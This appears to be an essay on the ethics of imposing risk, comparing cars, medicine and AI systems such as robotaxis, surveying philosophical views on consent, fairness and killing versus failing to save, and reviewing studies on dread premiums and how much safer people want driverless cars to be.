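Cars, medicine and AI all expose different people in different ways.

| Person | Knows the risk? | Cost of avoiding it | Who else helps create it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Roughly | Low for an outing, high for a commute with no bus | Other drivers |
| Pedestrian hit by a car | Roughly | Keeping away from roads | Drivers |
| Patient who consents to surgery | Yes, if the doctors explain it | Low for a cosmetic operation, possibly death in an emergency | The surgical team |
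| Robotaxi passenger | Only if there is a reliable record | Low where there are other ways to travel | The company and other drivers |
| Cyclist beside the robotaxi | Only if there is a reliable record | Taking another route or giving up cycling | The company |
| Person who never uses AI | Usually not | Often too high for anyone to pay | Organisations that use AI |

Driving to work may be a much less voluntary risk than driving for pleasure, even in the same car and on the same road. Someone driving for pleasure still hasn't chosen the risk of being hit by a drunk driver, and a pedestrian who chooses to walk doesn't choose how fast the traffic goes.

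Medicine also mixes chosen and unchosen risks. A patient who consents to an operation knows more about her risk than most drivers know about theirs, but her consent does not mean she had a good alternative. Many patients who need urgent surgery could not safely refuse it. Parents decide for small children, and doctors sometimes have to decide for unconscious adults. Heavy use of antibiotics also breeds resistant infections, which can kill people who never took the drugs.

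People taking the survey were instructed to choose a rating near the middle of the scale if an activity had both voluntary and involuntary risks. In 2013, motor vehicles scored 3.04 and surgery 3.99, compared with 1.57 for skiing. It is therefore wrong to dismiss deaths from cars and medicine as the result of people's own choices, and then demand far lower death rates from AI because nobody chose it.

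The robotaxi passenger has chosen the ride but cannot control it. Airline passengers are in the same position, and people in the survey rated commercial flying as slightly more voluntary than motor vehicles but much less controllable. Control can matter for practical reasons. Suppose a careful, sober driver has half the average risk. If robotaxis kill 80 people where human drivers kill 100, they are safer than the average driver but more dangerous than she is. She has a good reason to keep driving herself, but not to stop anyone else from taking a robotaxi.

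The cyclist has a stronger complaint because she chose neither the robotaxi nor its route. But she did not choose the human driver it replaced either, and both vehicles are equally hard for her to avoid. If the robotaxi is less likely to kill her, her lack of choice gives her no reason to prefer the human driver. She might reply that she also drives, so she and other drivers put each other at risk, while the company takes no such risk itself. That is a better argument, but it is about fairness between people rather than whether she chose the risk.

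The person who never uses AI has the least choice of the six. A hospital's software might misread her scan, or a fault in a program might cut off her electricity. She would find it very difficult to avoid every organisation that uses AI, and she usually can't find out which ones do. She may still benefit if the software catches tumours that doctors miss. In the 2013 survey, people tended to see greater benefits in the activities they rated as more involuntary, and Fox-Glassman and Weber suggested that society may be more willing to impose a risky technology on its members when it is very useful. The hospital could give her more choice without making the software safer, by telling her that it uses AI and letting her ask for a doctor to read the scan instead.

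## Putting people at risk without their agreement

People impose most everyday risks on one another without agreement. Although a hospital can ask a patient whether software may read her scan, a city cannot ask every resident about every vehicle that passes. Moral philosophers have looked for a rule for deciding when it is fair to impose risks on people who haven't agreed to them.

Two simple rules about imposing risk have unacceptable results. The first, a right not to be put at any risk by others, would forbid driving and even making toast. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that making toast has a tiny chance, at most about one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. The second rule counts only total gains and losses, so it allows a government to sacrifice a few people whenever small gains to many others add up to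 more.

In a hypothetical region of one million people, traffic kills 100 people a year, and everyone faces the same risk. A company offers to replace the human drivers with one of two machines. The first, the even machine, would halve everyone's risk. The second, the uneven machine, would drive only on a few fast roads. It would remove the risk for most people but multiply it by ten for the 50,000 who live beside those roads, none of whom use the service.

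| | Yearly risk for roadside residents (50,000) | Yearly risk for everyone else (950,000) | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Even machine | 5 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 | 50 |
| Uneven machine | 100 in 100,000 | 0 | 50 |

Most people would probably choose the machine that spreads the risk evenly, although the death tolls are the same. It is hard to justify that choice with a principle that wouldn't also forbid everyday activities that put others at slight risk, such as making toast, which could start a fire.

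### Adding up the deaths

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one with the highest expected total of well-being. If every death is equally bad, they would judge the two machines equally good, and the uneven one better if its designers cut its deaths to 49. Hansson objected that this treats people as mere carriers of gains and losses, so that a large enough gain to one person always justifies a loss to another. His example was a polluting Swedish factory that does the country more good than harm, but whose neighbours bear all of the health risk and get only a small share of the money.

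People who design machines have a special reason to decide by the total number of lives saved. The philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines a rescue centre that can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 percent chance of saving three. Someone who faces this choice once could reasonably take the certain rescue. But a designer who sets the rule for a hundred such choices can expect to save 150 people by taking the gamble each time and only 100 by taking the certain rescue, with less than a 0.5 percent chance that gambling turns out worse. Thoma does not think this settles how designers should choose. Repeating the choice makes the total more predictable, but the deaths can still fall on the same group, as with the uneven machine, where the same 50,000 people lose every year.

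A utilitarian could reply that the people who gain could compensate the residents. At the Department of Transportation's $14.20 per micromort, each resident's extra risk is valued at $12,780 a year, or $639 million for all of them. Everyone else gains $1,420 each, or $1,349 million in total, so they could compensate the residents in full and still be $710 million ahead. Much of the unfairness disappears if they do pay, but otherwise the residents bear the danger and get no money. Even payment is not the same as agreement, because some residents might refuse $12,780 if asked.

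### A right not to be put at risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked how likely a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it also violates someone's rights. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson gave a case that makes it appealing to think people have a right not to be put at risk. A man clearing his land throws a log onto the highway, and a woman walking there sees it in time and steps around it. The man seems to have wronged her, although she is unhurt.

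Thomson rejected the idea that the risk was itself a harm. If someone plays Russian roulette on a man who never finds out, and the gun doesn't fire, it is hard to see what harm he has suffered. A right not to be put at risk would therefore have to be separate from the right not to be harmed, and it would need a limit so that it didn't forbid everyday acts that put others at slight risk, such as making toast.

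The obvious limit is a cap on each person's probability of death. HSE's ceiling for the public, 10 in 100,000 a year, seems to give the right result for the two machines, since it would allow the even one and rule out the uneven one. But Smith describes two kinds of case that any such cap gets wrong. Suppose a man picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which is loaded, with a single bullet, and fires it at a stranger's head. The stranger's risk is 1 in 600,000, a thirtieth of each person's yearly risk from the even machine, yet a passer-by could rightly use force to stop the man.

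People can also get under the limit by spreading the danger. Smith borrows an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a man can dump a chemical in a pond or a river. The pond carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of harming his one neighbour, and the river a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people. Using the river is far more likely to hurt someone (about 63 percent), but a limit set between the two individual risks forbids only the pond. Similarly, a machine that exposed a million people to a 9-in-100,000 yearly risk of death each could kill 90 people a year and stay under HSE's ceiling, while a machine that killed two a year among 10,000 people would exceed it.

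McCarthy accepts that every risk infringes a right, but allows infringements for good enough reasons. For example, a person who will die without a drug may take it from someone else's stockpile. Smith objects that a wish for toast is a very poor reason, so a right that can be infringed for it can't be worth much. The two machines are also a problem for McCarthy's view. The even machine infringes a million people's rights and the uneven one 50,000 people's, but each of those 50,000 faces twenty times the risk. If an infringement matters in proportion to the risk, the machines tie again, as they did for the utilitarian.

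Smith suggests that the right is against harms that would be a *normal* result of an action, meaning harms that would need no special explanation. The stranger's death from the revolver would need none, however many guns there were, whereas a neighbour's death from someone making toast would need one, such as faulty wiring.

This works well for toast and revolvers, but it is less helpful with a machine that kills 50 people every year. If each crash has a special explanation, such as a failed sensor, then no death is normal and the uneven machine infringes nobody's right. If deaths are regular enough to count as normal, then on Smith's account at least one person is at high risk, and if everyone's risk is equal, everyone is at high risk. The even machine would then infringe a million people's rights, as human drivers already do. Smith allows that people may also have a right against high probabilities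 of harm. That right would protect the residents, but it would again be difficult to decide where to set the limit.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon judges actions by whether they can be justified to each person separately. On this view, called contractualism, an action is right if it follows from a principle that no one could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, so small complaints from many people cannot be added together. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) repeats Scanlon's example of a worker who is trapped in a television transmitter room and suffering painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. On the contractualist view, the rescuers should help him however many millions are watching.

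Risky projects are a harder case because someone may have a serious complaint under any rule. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon considered a principle that allows such projects if people take a certain level of care. Someone badly injured despite the precautions has an obvious reason to reject that principle, but people who benefit from the project have a reason to reject a stricter one.

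Contractualists disagree about when to weigh these complaints. Some consider each person's prospects before anyone acts, while others consider outcomes and focus on the complaint of whoever ends up worst off. The philosopher Johann Frick defends judging by prospects with an example that *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes and criticises. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg in each child. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. If complaints are judged by outcomes, the doctors should use the vaccine that paralyses, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who loses the use of a leg.

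Frick asks what the doctors would choose for one child alone. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the vaccine that paralyses is worth 8 to that child and the risky vaccine is worth 9.99. The same holds for every other child. Doctors who choose the risky vaccine can therefore tell each family that they did what was best for its child. They couldn't say that if they had chosen the other vaccine. Rüger admits to finding this argument "very seductive".

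Judging by prospects also explains what is wrong with the uneven machine. Its residents can complain of a risk of 100 in 100,000, compared with at most 5 in 100,000 for anyone exposed to the even machine. Judging by outcomes doesn't distinguish the two machines, since each kills 50 people, all with equally strong complaints.

But this explanation depends on knowing who is in danger. Suppose the uneven machine endangers only the 50,000 people who carry a certain gene, and nobody knows who they are. Each person has a 5 percent chance of carrying it, and carriers face a risk of 100 in 100,000, so everyone's overall risk is 5 in 100,000. The machine is now as good as the even one if we judge it by each person's prospects, but a blood test that identified the carriers would make it unacceptable again.

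Rüger supports this objection with a more extreme case. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them made of weaker glass. He will either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with permanent disfigurement that lowers their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if he shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so under Frick's view the unknown person would be left to die. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should matter, and thinks that trading one life for 25 lesser injuries adds up harms in the way contractualists set out to avoid.

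Discussing a similar vaccine case, Frick answers that doctors can still justify the vaccine to every child when it would cost too much to find out who is in danger. That is reasonable if no affordable blood test exists, but it doesn't excuse a company that could pay for the test and would rather not know.

Steuwer proposes instead to count the full complaint of anyone whose fate is already fixed, even if nobody can name them. The gene carriers could then object as strongly as the roadside residents. But if pure chance picks the victim, nobody has more than a small complaint. Steuwer discusses a case by the philosopher Michael Otsuka in which a giant roulette wheel will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians unless a man in Florida loses his leg. Steuwer would allow the wheel, but Otsuka objects that one real person is going to die, and his objection is hard to dismiss.

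Judging by prospects can also lead to many more deaths. Suppose another version of the uneven machine kills only five people a year, all among 500 residents who each face a 1-in-100 risk. Those residents still have by far the strongest complaints, so the company would have to use the even machine, which kills 45 more people a year. Frick recognises this problem in a case about a trapped miner. The money needed to rescue him could instead cut the risk of death for 1,000 other miners from 3 percent to 1 percent, saving about 20 of them. Frick's theory favours rescuing the trapped man, but Frick thinks the theory goes too far when enough other lives are at stake, and that the total loss of life must then count as well.

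Rüger calls this ad hoc, since any theory can avoid bad results by borrowing another theory's answers, but that seems too harsh. A person can care a lot about fairness to the residents and still think that it doesn't justify 45 extra deaths. However, Frick has no way of telling how many deaths would be too many. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, reached a similarly modest conclusion, that judging by prospects may not provide a whole ethics of risk but does pick out considerations that any such ethics needs.

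The legal scholar Barbara Fried is more sceptical. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, she argues that many contractualist principles in effect add up gains and losses across people, and that the rest would forbid all ordinary conduct if applied beyond a few odd cases. Frick's view at least partly avoids the second objection, because it allows any risk that improves everyone's prospects, but the opaque boxes case suggests that it does not fully avoid the first.

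### Trading risks fairly

Hansson starts from a presumption that nobody may put anyone else at risk, then asks what can override it. A benefit to someone is not enough, because that standard would allow the uneven machine. But if the person at risk had to benefit from each particular act, anyone in Stockholm could stop a stranger from driving there.

His solution is to let people trade risks. You may endanger me by driving because I may do the same to you, and we are both better off than if neither of us could drive. The risks need not be the same kind. You might live near a factory whose products you never use, while its customers live near the factory that supplies you.

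Hansson adds that the gains must be fairly shared. Otherwise a society could give all its dangerous work to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society. He concludes that a risk is acceptable only if it is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits the person exposed. The even machine easily meets this condition, but the uneven machine does so only if the residents get something substantial in return, perhaps the $12,780 a year.

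It is hard to decide how much of social life the system should include. If it includes public services, the company could say that the residents benefit from hospitals and schools that its taxes help to pay for, and the rule would allow almost any risk. If it includes only the company's own service, the residents can veto the risk, and so can anyone who lives near something useful that they don't use. Hansson called the rule preliminary and did not settle this.

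Even so, the rule requires the company to explain why these residents in particular should bear the risk, and a low total risk doesn't explain that. The authorities could also record who gains and loses from each project they approve. If the same people live beside the fast roads, the airport and the incinerator, it is hard to believe the claim that people are trading risks with one another.

### Killing and failing to save

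One objection still applies to the even machine. Its vehicles will kill 50 people a year. If the company stays away, it will kill nobody. It will fail to save people from human drivers, but many people think that is much less serious than killing.

Thomson drew a distinction of this kind. She held that people have a claim not to be harmed by others, but that "nobody has a claim to be saved". In one of her examples, a man switches on a light and, through an extraordinary series of coincidences, burns someone else. In another, a woman leaves her baby on a doorstep at night. The householder is asleep, unaware of the baby, and finds it dead from the cold in the morning. Neither the man nor the householder is to blame, and both will feel terrible, but of the two, only the man has infringed anyone's claim.

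Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that harm should be taken especially seriously because death and severe injury take away powers that people need whatever they want from life, and few benefits add as much. Some American laws give safety this sort of priority. Pesticide residue on food must be low enough that it is reasonably certain to harm no one, whatever that costs. For hazardous air pollutants, the law requires the greatest reduction that regulators judge achievable. Under a feasibility standard, as Keating explains it, the even machine's owners would have to keep making it safer until further improvements threatened the service itself, even if preventing another death cost more than $14.2 million.

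This is a good reason to make the even machine safer, but a poor one to keep human drivers, who kill more people. Fried's *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* argues that, among activities that might hurt others, the possibility of harm cannot separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. That is clearly true of a choice between two kinds of vehicle, since both can kill.

A government is not in the householder's position either. If it bans the even machine, it licenses drivers who will kill 100 people when the machine would have killed 50. Thomson also described a railway switchman who forgets to throw a switch, so that two trains collide. She was sure we would say he caused the deaths, although other people also failed to throw the switch, and she found it hard to explain how his duty could make the difference. An authority responsible for road safety is more like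 the switchman than like a passer-by.

The company has no such duty and may stay out of the region. But if it does come, the distinction between killing and failing to save gives the government little reason to turn it away. The distinction counts more against the uneven machine, because it kills different people from the ones it protects.

### When different people die

The even machine might also kill people who would otherwise have lived. *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think* (Lin, 2013) discussed this problem when about 32,000 people a year died on American roads. If driverless cars halved that number, they might do it by saving 20,000 of those people and killing 4,000 others who would have survived with human drivers.

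In 2016 a Tesla driver died when his car, running on its Autopilot system, drove under a truck crossing the road. Lin argued in *Tesla Autopilot Crash* that a human driver would have seen the truck and braked or swerved. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a reporter that Autopilot would save about half a million lives a year if every car had it. Even if Musk was right, his estimate would not be an answer to a family who said that this man would be alive if he had been driving himself.

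Lin compared the problem to Derek Parfit's puzzle about future generations. If we use up a natural resource, we also change who is born, so most of the people who inherit the shortage could not have existed if we had conserved the resource. Lin recognized that the comparison is imperfect. The new crash victims already exist and would otherwise have gone on living, so they have a complaint that Parfit's future people lack.

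One of Lin's two replies in defense of the cars is that nobody has a right not to be an accident victim. Thomson would disagree, because she thought people can infringe a claim by causing harm even when they are not at fault. A victim's family could accept that the company was entitled to run its cars and still think it owed them something.

The other reply is better. Chance decides whom human drivers kill, and no one could name them beforehand, so there is no reason why they should die and not others. Suppose the even machine saves 70 of the 100 people whom human drivers would have killed, and kills 20 others. Before it starts, everyone's risk falls from 10 to 5 in 100,000, and nobody knows who will be saved or killed. Everyone therefore has the same reason to want the machine, including the 20 it will kill. This may not comfort their families, but without the machine 70 other families would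 have lost someone.

This reply works only if nobody could have known. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes the philosopher John Oberdiek's view that people must take reasonable care to investigate before they act, though their duties depend on what they can be expected to find out. Suppose the machine's software often fails to recognise wheelchairs. Wheelchair users are then in danger from the first day, much like the people with the gene, and a company that never tested for this can't use ignorance as an excuse. Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse over time, because after a year of crashes the company can look at who died. If it finds a pattern and changes nothing, it is choosing to run a machine that puts some people at greater risk than others.

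Lin doubted that people would accept every net saving of lives. If driverless cars saved all 32,000 victims but killed 31,000 others, 1,000 fewer people would die, yet we would hesitate. He thought it would be arbitrary to insist that the cars save two or three times as many people as they kill. But someone who counts every death equally also has a good reason to hesitate, because the estimate of 31,000 new deaths may be too low. If it is too low by a little over 3 percent, the cars save nobody overall. In the example with 20,000 saved and 4,000 killed, new deaths would have to reach five times the estimate before the benefit disappeared.

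### Who shares the risks of AI

Driving comes close to the trade Hansson describes, since most adults both drive and risk being hit by other drivers. A robotaxi company takes no such risk in return. This matters less if cyclists are safer than before, and much more while the company's system is unproven. IEEE Spectrum's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Could Have Been Much Worse* warned that a car using Autopilot would one day hit people "who never chose to run the risk of testing Autopilot".

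Other uses of AI divide the risks and benefits differently. When software reads medical scans, the patients it might harm are also the ones it might help, though it could work less well for some groups than for others. When a chemical plant replaces half its night staff with a program, the owners save money but the neighbours bear the risk of its errors, possibly without any fall in total deaths.

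Running the same software on many machines adds to the problem. Human drivers and doctors make their own decisions, whereas a designer, as Thoma points out, makes one decision for a great many machines. A fault in that software could endanger the same kind of person everywhere, so the losses would be less likely to even out than those caused by careless drivers, who endanger different people in different places.

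It is hard to say who has agreed to these risks. Someone who uses an AI system may accept a risk to herself, but she can't accept one on her neighbour's behalf. Requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a veto, which Hansson thought would bring society to a standstill. A legislature can agree on behalf of its citizens, which counts for a good deal after a real public debate, but not on behalf of people in other countries whom the same system puts at risk.

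One could argue instead that people would agree, if asked, to anything that made them safer. This is convincing for the even machine, because everyone can see that their own risk has halved. For many uses of AI, nobody has the figures to show whose risk has fallen. Hansson also noted that people follow different rules when they are uncertain. Suppose the region had to choose a machine before anyone knew where they would live. Each person would face a risk of 5 in 100,000 either way, so some would have no preference. A more cautious person would reject the other machine to avoid a 5 percent chance of living beside the fast roads. A developer who claims that everyone would agree to its system should therefore publish the risk to each group as well as the total.

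## Paying more to prevent some kinds of death

Even when people share a risk fairly, they may care more about preventing some of the resulting deaths than others. Economists call the extra amount people will pay to prevent one kind of death a premium. Few people can say what they would pay to remove a one-in-a-million risk, so researchers often measure the premium by asking people to trade one kind of death against another.

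Suppose two safety schemes cost the same, and one would prevent 10 deaths on the railways while the other would prevent 10 on the roads. A woman tells an interviewer that she prefers the railway scheme. The interviewer then raises the number of road deaths prevented until the woman thinks the schemes are equally good. If that happens at 15, she values preventing a railway death 1.5 times as highly as preventing a road death.

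Other studies ask about a person's own safety. She chooses which of two risks to increase slightly, then says how large the increase would have to be before she would switch to the other. If A and B are two causes of death, the rule is:

value of A ÷ value of B = change in risk from B ÷ change in risk from A

where the two changes are ones she finds equally good or equally bad.

### The Underground and the roads

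After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground asked economists whether it should spend more than road planners do to prevent a death. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) concluded that the Underground should spend substantially more. It found that the premium came entirely from concerns about control, voluntariness and responsibility, not from the possibility of a large disaster.

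*The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013), a later history of this research, reports that about 220 people who used both the Underground and cars met in 30 small groups. They compared schemes that would each prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years. Forty-one percent preferred to prevent the Underground deaths, 15 percent preferred the road deaths, and 44 percent thought the schemes equally good. On average, they valued preventing an Underground death 1.51 times as highly as preventing a road death.

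That figure depends on the method of averaging. Suppose half of a group values Underground deaths twice as highly as road deaths, and the other half does the reverse. The average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which looks like a premium for the Underground. But if the researchers divide the road value by the Underground value instead, they get an equal premium for the roads. They later adopted a method that gives each person's preferred scheme a score of 1 and the other scheme a fraction of that. In this example both schemes average 0.75, so the premium disappears.

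With the new method, the Underground premium fell from 51 percent to 16 percent. Jones-Lee and Spackman described the two values as effectively equal, which slightly overstates their similarity, since nearly three times as many people favoured the Underground as favoured the roads.

In a similar study in 1998, 130 people valued preventing a rail death 0.83 times as much as preventing a road death. Soon afterwards, a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people. When researchers repeated the study with 150 people, the ratio rose to 1.003. News coverage of the crash may explain the rise. But the researchers had also recruited more regular rail users, and those who travelled at least 1,000 miles a year by train gave a ratio of 1.157.

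### Separating dread from the size of the risk

People may dread train crashes but also know that they are unlikely to die in one. In *Dread risks* (2006), Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of dread from the effect of knowing that the risk is low. HSE published a fuller account as *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (2007).

The researchers interviewed 78 people in four British cities. Each person first judged whether their own risk from various causes was above or below average. They then compared pairs of unnamed accidents, knowing only how likely each was to kill them. Later they made the same comparisons with the causes named, so that any change in their answers would reflect how they felt about the cause.

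Murder was the most dreaded cause of death. By the measure the researchers trusted most, people dreaded train accidents about 3.5 times as much as being hit by a vehicle while walking, and fires in public places about 2.8 times as much. Other ways of combining the same answers gave figures for trains ranging from about 0.5 to 19, so the ranking of causes is more reliable than the ratios.

But people also considered how large each risk already was. The average person's yearly risk of dying was 1,400 in 50 million in a car and 40 in 50 million on a train. Asked which of two unnamed risks to increase, 53 people tended to add to the smaller one until the two were closer to equal. Only five treated equal increases as equally bad. Chilton and colleagues concluded that the low risk of dying on a train cancels out the dread, and recommended using one value for all the causes they studied.

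This conclusion is weaker than it looks. It rests partly on an equation fitted to just five data points, two of them for roads. Levelling out two risks also does not make a person safer. The researchers showed that adding 10 in 50 million to either risk raises the total chance of death by almost exactly the same amount. If the levelling is a mistake, the single value depends on an error that happens to cancel a real feeling, and correcting the error would bring the premium back.

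### Who was to blame

The same HSE report includes a survey that asked people to judge, as citizens rather than with their own safety in mind, which of two sets of deaths was worse. The sets differed in the number of deaths, the victims' ages, how much they suffered before dying and who was to blame.

Blame made a large difference. When car drivers had caused their own deaths, 73 percent of people thought that the deaths of 10 rail passengers were worse than those of 25 drivers. When the road victims were car passengers and someone else was to blame, only 41 percent thought the rail deaths were worse.

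The researchers used the answers to estimate a weight for each kind of death. A rail passenger's death counted 1.73 times as much as that of a driver who was to blame. The ratio fell to 1.42 if nobody was to blame for the road death, and to 1.16 if someone else was. Even the 1.16 is partly due to the survey's wording, which described the rail passengers as suffering more in their last few minutes. If the road victims are assumed to suffer as much, the ratio falls to about 1.03.

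On the same estimates, a pedestrian's death counts about 4 percent more if a business is to blame than if another individual is. By that measure, a death caused by a company's driverless car would count only slightly more than one caused by a careless driver. But the difference is too small for this survey to establish, and the survey did not mention machines, which might provoke a different reaction.

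A more general reason for caution about these weights is that, in the researchers' model, people treated 50 deaths as only about 1.6 times as bad as 10. Answers that vary so little with the number of deaths are a poor guide to how many lives to give up for other concerns.

Still, Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, found the same concern with blame in two surveys totalling nearly 3,000 people. People valued preventing the death of a child trespasser taking a shortcut at 0.70 times the value of preventing the death of a responsible adult passenger in a train accident. The figure was 0.41 for an adult trespasser taking a shortcut and 0.33 for a drunk passenger who fell from a platform. This resembles the pattern Wolff suspected in railway spending.

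### Cancer

The case for a premium is strongest for cancer, because many people who die of it are ill for months or years first. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2014), in *Assessing whether there is a cancer premium*, surveyed a large, nationally representative American sample. Respondents valued preventing a case of cancer that would appear after ten years at $10.85 million, from which the researchers inferred a premium of 21 percent over preventing a sudden death.

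*Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* (2016) compared how much people value preventing death from cancer and instant death on the road. The illness before death accounted for most of the difference, and dread of cancer itself for less of it. The delay before symptoms appear also affected the value, because people tend to care less about later harms.

Such values can change within a few years. OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* describes identical surveys about cancer risks in 2014 and 2019. The value of a statistical life rose by 41 percent between them, which the researchers attributed to higher incomes and lower dread of cancer. One would expect less dread to reduce what people will pay, so dread may not be a simple guide to these values.

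### What governments do now

The U.S. Department of Transportation still used a single value for preventing a death, with no dread premium, when it updated its guidance page on 20 March 2026. Other American regulators also usually apply the ordinary value to cancer, according to *Estimated values of avoiding cancer risks by cancer site and population*, although economists still debate whether they should add a premium.

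In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to apply a premium based on age rather than cause, counting a child's death as twice an adult's in its calculations. It dropped the policy in a Federal Register (2026) notice dated 24 February, which cites critics who saw no sound reason for doubling the value.

Britain's rail industry has moved in the same direction. In 1994 British Rail began valuing the prevention of a death at £2 million, 2.8 times the value used for roads, in accidents that threatened many people or that passengers could do little to control. Since 2003 the industry has used the road value for every death. The researchers who ran the rail surveys later proposed a value about 60 percent lower for victims who behaved irresponsibly or illegally, but the industry apparently doubted that it could defend this in law.

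In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE makes an exception for cancer deaths, giving them twice the usual weight based on a preliminary assessment of what people would pay. Jones-Lee and Spackman reported in 2013 that this was HSE's only departure from a common value. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the government's current guide to appraising policies, lets departments and public bodies develop their own supplementary guidance in consultation with the Treasury, which leaves room for similar exceptions.

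### What a premium costs

Suppose a health department can afford only one of two programmes. One would prevent 10 sudden deaths, and the other five deaths of a kind that people dread. If the department counts each dreaded death double, the programmes tie, and it may choose the one that saves five people. If that programme would save six, the department has to choose it, because 6 × 2 is more than 10. Four more people then die than if the department had counted every death the same.

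A larger premium on preventing dreaded deaths can lead to more deaths overall. If each dreaded death has a weight of *w*, preventing 100 ÷ *w* of them counts as much as preventing 100 other deaths.

| Source of the weight | Weight | Dreaded deaths equal to 100 others | Most lives the choice could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Rail, 1994 | 2.8 | 36 | 64 |
| HSE, for cancer | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Underground study, first calculation | 1.51 | 66 | 34 |
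| Viscusi and colleagues, for cancer | 1.21 | 83 | 17 |
| Underground study, recalculated | 1.16 | 86 | 14 |

A premium for preventing some kinds of death can lead to more deaths overall when the money comes from a fixed safety budget, because other people lose their protection. If two programmes would save the same number of people, the premium only decides which one to fund. A premium also need not lead to more deaths if the people who want it pay for it themselves. Rail passengers who accept higher fares for safer trains, for example, give up meals out or holidays.

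### Whose judgement should decide

A government that consults the public about the value of safety also seems to have a reason to respect the public's willingness to pay more to prevent some kinds of death. Jones-Lee and Spackman treat the idea that public decisions should reflect the preferences of those affected as a basic principle of cost-benefit analysis. An official who trusts people's views on how much safety is worth, but not on which deaths matter most, has to explain why.

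One explanation is fairness. British public bodies use the same value for everyone, even though richer people will pay more for safety and willingness to pay falls after middle age. These bodies have already decided that some preferences should not affect how much protection a person gets. Someone at risk of an ordinary death could reasonably ask them to set aside preferences about kinds of death too.

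A compromise is to follow only informed preferences, which would address some of Sunstein's doubts about public judgements. Chilton and colleagues suggested testing preferences by giving three groups negative, neutral or positive information about a hazard and comparing the values they report. If a premium disappears when people learn how safe they are, there is little reason to spend public money on it. The cancer premium would probably remain, since learning more about a long illness does not make it less unpleasant.

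But an informed preference can still be unfair. Someone who knows all the facts about railway deaths may still think a drunk passenger deserves a third of the protection of a sober one. Officials would then have to decide whether that is a sound judgement about responsibility or too harsh a penalty for drinking.

The simplest policy is to save as many lives as possible. News coverage cannot sway it, but it ignores the difference between dying instantly and dying after years of pain. Officials can correct this by counting suffering separately and giving it the same weight whether a factory, a medicine or a new machine causes it. This still weights technologies equally, because the extra value depends on what the victim goes through.

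### Paying to relieve fear

Fear mostly affects people whom the hazard will never kill. Suppose a million passengers would each pay £2 to stop worrying about fires in tunnels. Relieving their fear is worth £2 million whether the safety measure prevents one death or ten. That is £2 million per death prevented in the first case and £200,000 in the second, so no fixed premium per death can represent the value of relieving fear.

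Passengers get this relief only from measures they know about, whereas removing a carcinogen from drinking water spares people years of illness even if they never learn it was there. Surveys that ask only which deaths people would rather prevent cannot separate these benefits. A government that wants to reduce fear should measure how afraid people are before and after it acts. If brighter stations and more staff calm passengers as well as an expensive sprinkler system does, the government can choose those and spend the rest of the money where it will save the most lives.

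## Killed by a person or by a machine

British Rail once counted some deaths 2.8 times as heavily as deaths on the roads. People seem to want an even larger difference between driverless cars and human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China and concluded that respondents wanted driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

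### Where the multiple comes from

The researchers derived that figure from participants' answers, and no participant named it directly. They randomly assigned each person to judge either human-driven or driverless traffic. Participants read a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and marked each one "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The death rates ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. Liu, Wang and Vincent later used the same method in South Korea as well, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*.

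The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance. In both groups, the share of people who accepted a risk fell as the risk rose, in nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The researchers could therefore pick a share, such as half the group, and read off the risk that this share would accept. Dividing one group's figure by the other's gives the multiple:

required multiple = risk accepted from human drivers ÷ risk accepted from driverless cars

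| Micromorts a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that half would accept from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Risk that half would accept from driverless cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual risk on the roads at the time | 85 | 188 |

For half of the South Koreans, the multiple was 10 ÷ 2.2, or about 4.5. Averaged over shares of people from 30 to 80 percent, it was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. People asked for a lower multiple when the crashes only injured someone, 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

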